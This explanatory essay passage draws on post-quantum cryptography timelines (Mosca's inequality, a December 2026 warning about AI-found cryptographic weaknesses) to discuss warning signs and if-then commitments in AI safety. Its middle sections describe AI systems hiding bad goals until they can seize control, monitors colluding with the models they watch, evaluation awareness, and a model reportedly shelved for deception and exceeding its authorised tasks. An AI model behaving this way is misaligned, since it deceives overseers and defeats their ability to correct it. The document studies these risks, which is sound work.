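The government had begun looking for a successor in 1997 and adopted one in 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits. In the meantime, many banks used Triple DES, which applies the old code three times with different keys. NIST, the US standards institute, allowed new encryption with Triple DES through 2023, 25 years after the foundation's demonstration.

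Longer keys are much less help against a quantum computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. His method also works against elliptic-curve codes, the main alternative to RSA. According to SMBlog, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it told those who hadn't moved to save their money for codes that would resist quantum computers. NIST released the first standards for such "post-quantum" codes in 2024.

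In October 2026, NIST set out its final timetable for phasing out cryptography that a quantum computer could break. It will discourage RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), and its standards will forbid them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nobody knows for certain when such a computer will arrive, as CyberScoop notes, so NIST had to choose the dates without knowing when these methods would become unsafe.

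### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation should already be moving:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years an organisation's secrets have to stay secret, y is how many years it needs to switch codes, and z is how many years remain until attackers can break the present code. If the inequality holds, the organisation is late. The secrecy period counts because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the code, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

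Suppose a tax office must keep returns secret for seven years and needs five years to switch to a new code. It will send its last return under the old code in year 5, and that return must stay secret until year 12. If someone breaks the old code in year 15, the office has three years to spare. If someone breaks it in year 8, every return sent between year 1 and year 5 becomes readable too soon. The table compares the tax office with two other invented organisations.

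| | Secrecy, x | Switching time, y | x + y | Years to spare if z = 15 | Years to spare if z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Tax office | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 | −4 |
| Hospital | 30 | 5 | 35 | −20 | −27 |

News that z has fallen from 15 years to 8 changes only the tax office's decision. The shop can still wait, and the hospital was already late when z was 15. The hospital can't protect records that somebody has already copied, but each year sooner that it finishes the switch protects another year of new records. For the same reason, a spy agency should worry sooner than most people. According to SMBlog, the NSA has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people care who reads their shopping history that far in the future.

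Organisations tend to underestimate y, the time it takes to switch. In 2008 the White House told federal agencies to add digital signatures to their internet domain names by December 2009. The agencies had guidance and a pilot project, yet Hurst reports that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains nearly seventeen years after the deadline. Hardware adds delay. If a device bought today will run for twenty years and its maker would have to replace the circuit board to change its code, the switch could take the full twenty years. Federal agencies also need NIST to check products before they buy them, and the reporter Johnson quotes a NIST official who wanted to clear a backlog of products waiting to be checked.

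Mosca's inequality applies to other safety arguments if we define its variables more broadly. Then x is how long people stay exposed after someone relies on the argument, y is how long it takes to put a replacement into use, and z is how long the condition the argument depends on will last.

For an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, x can be close to zero, because the developer can withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, x is as long as anyone keeps a copy. If a developer releases such a model because it is too weak to help attackers, it has to remain too weak for years, even as the tools used with it improve.

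The inequality also implies that a signpost is useful only if it appears at least x + y before the condition fails. The rifled guns at Eastbourne breached a tower with walls like Fort Pulaski's 20 months before the fort fell, but the fort had taken about 18 years to build.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the call the same day.

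Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected codes or described the methods.

Many people confused these findings with a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes the two and reports that outside cryptographers found the lattice paper interesting but no threat to codes in use. NIST (2026) examined the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this assurance seems to cover only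 the published paper, not the secret findings. The companies' joint statement covers the secret findings, but outsiders can't check it.

Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports from inside the companies that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

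Alspach (2026) writes in *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* that the industry had long assumed quantum computers would be what finally broke today's encryption. Signposts based on that assumption would have tracked the number of components in quantum computers and shown nothing unusual in 2026.

They had left out one driver, the scarcity of mathematicians. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses "have always existed", so some of the mathematics was never as hard as people believed. The codes stayed safe because nobody had found the weaknesses, or at least nobody had reported finding them. Finding them took skilled people years of work, so this driver is a human bottleneck.

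A rough rule shows how much that matters. If a problem has resisted n years of expert work, and little else is known about it, the chance that it falls during the next m years of expert work is about:

P = m / (n + m)

Suppose people have spent 10,000 working years on a problem without solving it, and add 100 more every calendar year. The chance that somebody solves it in the coming year is about 1%. If AI systems add the equivalent of another 5,000 years of work in that year, the chance rises to about 34%. The record of failure is still accurate, but it describes what a limited number of people could do. The 34% estimate may be too high, because AI systems might repeat what people have already tried, or too low, if they try things that people would not.

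The planners were preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. But Anthropic and OpenAI write that the post-quantum standards depend on different mathematics, which does not have the same weaknesses. An organisation that had already adopted those standards was therefore protected from these discoveries too.

This was partly luck. Better mathematics could have weakened the new codes instead of the old ones. Anthropic said its November paper lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the new standards use. The ability to change codes again at short notice would be a hedge against every driver. Hurst wants organisations to build that ability during the present move and practise using it.

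### Will there be warning before AI can win?

Cryptographers got their warning while the codes still worked, but researchers disagree about whether anyone would get a usable warning before AI systems became able to take control from people by force or deception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the crucial test would come too late to learn from. Until AI systems can win a contest with humans, a system with bad goals has good reason to behave, because people would catch it and retrain it if it didn't. Once AI systems can win, that reason is gone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a national dictator by first letting the candidate play dictator of a town. The townspeople can still throw the mock dictator out, so good behaviour there reveals little about what the same person would do with an army.

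They also expect many other things to change around the same time. AI systems would become more capable than any person, and then more capable than all people combined. Each generation would do most of the work of building the next. Systems would have options they had never had in training. A method that worked on earlier models would have to work despite all these changes the first time it was used on the new systems.

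*The Problem*, from MIRI, the research institute where both men work, also argues that many of the difficulties do not appear in systems weak enough to be safe, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". It points out that within about a year, computers went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best.

Critics ask which things would change at once, and why. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the many differences between the two places. The changes that matter might include developers becoming unable to catch a model that only pretends to share their goals, a model learning to design new weapons, or AI systems assigned to watch other AI systems starting to help them instead. If progress is gradual, the critics see no reason for these changes to happen together, and developers could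 study each one before the others happened. They also find it implausible that many generations of models, given more and more responsibility, would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because steady progress can produce sudden results. In the rating system for chess and Go, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win this share of games:

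1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Whether people get a warning depends partly on whether they measure the ability or wait for the outcome. A program rated 600 points below a champion wins 3% of games. If it gains 100 points a month, it wins half after six months and 97% after a year. Someone who tracked its rating would have forecast when it would overtake the champion to within weeks, while someone who only watched for victories over champions would have had hardly any notice. MIRI's example is therefore compatible with gradual progress, though AlphaGo also arrived years before most experts expected.

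The two views predict different things:

| | If many conditions change together | If conditions change one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour before AI could win | Mostly minor, because a capable system would wait for better odds | Frequent, and growing more serious with each generation |
| Fixes for that misbehaviour | Work on every model until the one that matters | Sometimes fail on the next model, in ways researchers can study |
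| Early attempts to take control | Rare or absent | Some, perhaps by systems that expect a successor to replace them |
| Best use of time | Stop until theory is much better | Test, correct and proceed |

Most of what has happened so far is consistent with both views. Models have misbehaved in ways that developers noticed, as the critics expected. But the other side also expects visible failures. They think developers will patch each one with a method that reduces the misbehaviour without removing its cause, because the product is too valuable to withdraw. The remaining misbehaviour would then be the hardest to see. Some of them would be more hopeful if developers could bring lying and sabotage close to zero in today's models. Others warn that even a falling rate could be misleading, since training may remove only the misbehaviour that testers can detect.

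Evaluation awareness is a fair test of the critics' claim that conditions fail gradually. It rose over several generations of models, and researchers measured the rise, so this condition did not fail overnight. However, developers did not learn from those measurements how to make their tests trustworthy again. Even when a condition fails slowly enough for people to notice, they may have nothing to replace it with.

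Critics accept that if AI improved fast enough, many conditions would fail effectively at once for the people trying to respond, so speed matters more than whether progress is strictly continuous. Suppose five conditions fail a year apart and researchers need nine months to deal with each. The researchers stay ahead. If progress doubles in pace, the conditions fail six months apart, and the researchers fall three months further behind with each one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before therefore weakens the critics' case, even though the improvement has been gradual.

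Even slow progress would not settle whether a system behaves well only because it could not win. Researchers would have more time to look for evidence, but they still could not test the system in the situation that matters most, one in which it could win. The critics' best answer is that a system unsure of its chances will sometimes overestimate them and try too early.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and to delay the model if they are not ready. The capability threshold signals when the protections are needed. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own.

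Mosca's inequality implies that a threshold has to trigger well before the danger, so that there is time to act. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by aiming to trigger while a model still had a sixth of the "effective compute" that would make it dangerous. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. If it grows tenfold a year, that margin lasts about nine months, and if it grows a hundredfold, less than five. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be late in both cases.

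The commitment changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against help with weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it acted sooner than it would have under a rule that required proof.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The original had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stricter measures are now in the second group. It replaces the promise to pause with public goals for safety work and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic's two main reasons were that tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a careful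 company that stopped alone might only let less careful ones take the lead.

Both reasons are plausible, and both were foreseeable in 2023. The old promise depended on Anthropic being able to keep it without giving up too much. That was easy to believe while the threshold was distant and the company was small. As models approached the threshold, they also became more valuable, so a pause would have meant giving up more just as the promise started to matter. An if-then commitment is most credible when someone outside the company can enforce it, or when competitors are bound by the same one.

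Companies sometimes hold models back. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that a company under heavy competition can put a test result ahead of a launch date.

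The episode is weaker evidence about the hardest cases. The failure concerned how the model behaved, not how capable it was, and an unreliable model is also a poor product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using a model internally or training the next one. Both sides of the dispute about warning could cite the episode as support. OpenAI caught a visible failure before release, but outsiders can't tell whether it removed the cause or only the symptoms its tests detected.

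The cryptography findings led to a pause that no company had promised. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to stop this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it. The NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances for such research and let the agency see the results first. According to VandeHei, the government has also quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

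Government enforcement removes the risk that a company will break its word. But outsiders can't judge a secret threshold, and a pause restrains only those who obey it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause might even lengthen y for defenders, because they would learn later what they need to replace.

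### Too early or too late

A simple rule compares the two mistakes. Let C be the extra cost of replacing a protection now instead of later, L the loss if it fails before a replacement is ready, and p the chance of that happening. Replacing it now is worthwhile if:

p > C / L

In the earlier example of 100 protections, only one in six warnings was followed by a failure. Replacing a protection at every warning would still be worthwhile if a failure were more than six times as bad as a replacement.

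For catastrophic harms, p has to be based on evidence, such as evidence about a named driver, because L is so large that the rule would otherwise seem to justify acting on almost any fear. C can also be larger than it looks, because the replacement may be worse than what it replaces. SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, had survived years of expert study when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had rushed to adopt SIKE alone would have become vulnerable to anyone with a laptop, while its old encryption could have been broken only by a future quantum computer.

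Haste carries other risks. Soghoian fears a repeat of the year-2000 computer fix, but without the years of planning and testing, and with important systems going down during the change. Hurst reports that Britain's cyber security agency responded to the NSA's warning by repeating its existing timetable, under which organisations with high-value data or critical systems should finish their most important work by the start of 2031 and most others should take a measured approach.

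Early caution about AI has sometimes proved unnecessary. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. That delay did little harm, but a filter that stops biologists from getting help with vaccines could do much more, and the people harmed would be hard to count.

Cryptographers make an early switch less risky by adding the new protection before they remove the old one. In a hybrid scheme, two computers combine a key from an established code with a key from a post-quantum code, and an attacker has to break both. A hybrid that included SIKE would have been no weaker than the old code alone, even after SIKE was broken. Similarly, AI developers can keep access limits and human checks in place while they learn whether a new monitoring system works.

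They can also shorten y, the time the switch takes, which they control more than z, the time until the attack arrives. For the tax office, cutting the switch from five years to one helps as much as the attack arriving four years later. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now and have brought that forward to the first half of 2027, so much of the original schedule must have depended on how high a priority they gave the move. A federal agency with twenty-year-old equipment can't move that fast, but it can find out which devices it would have to replace. A developer can likewise build the safeguards for the next threshold early and run them on a model that doesn't need them yet, so that it finds the faults while they can do little harm.
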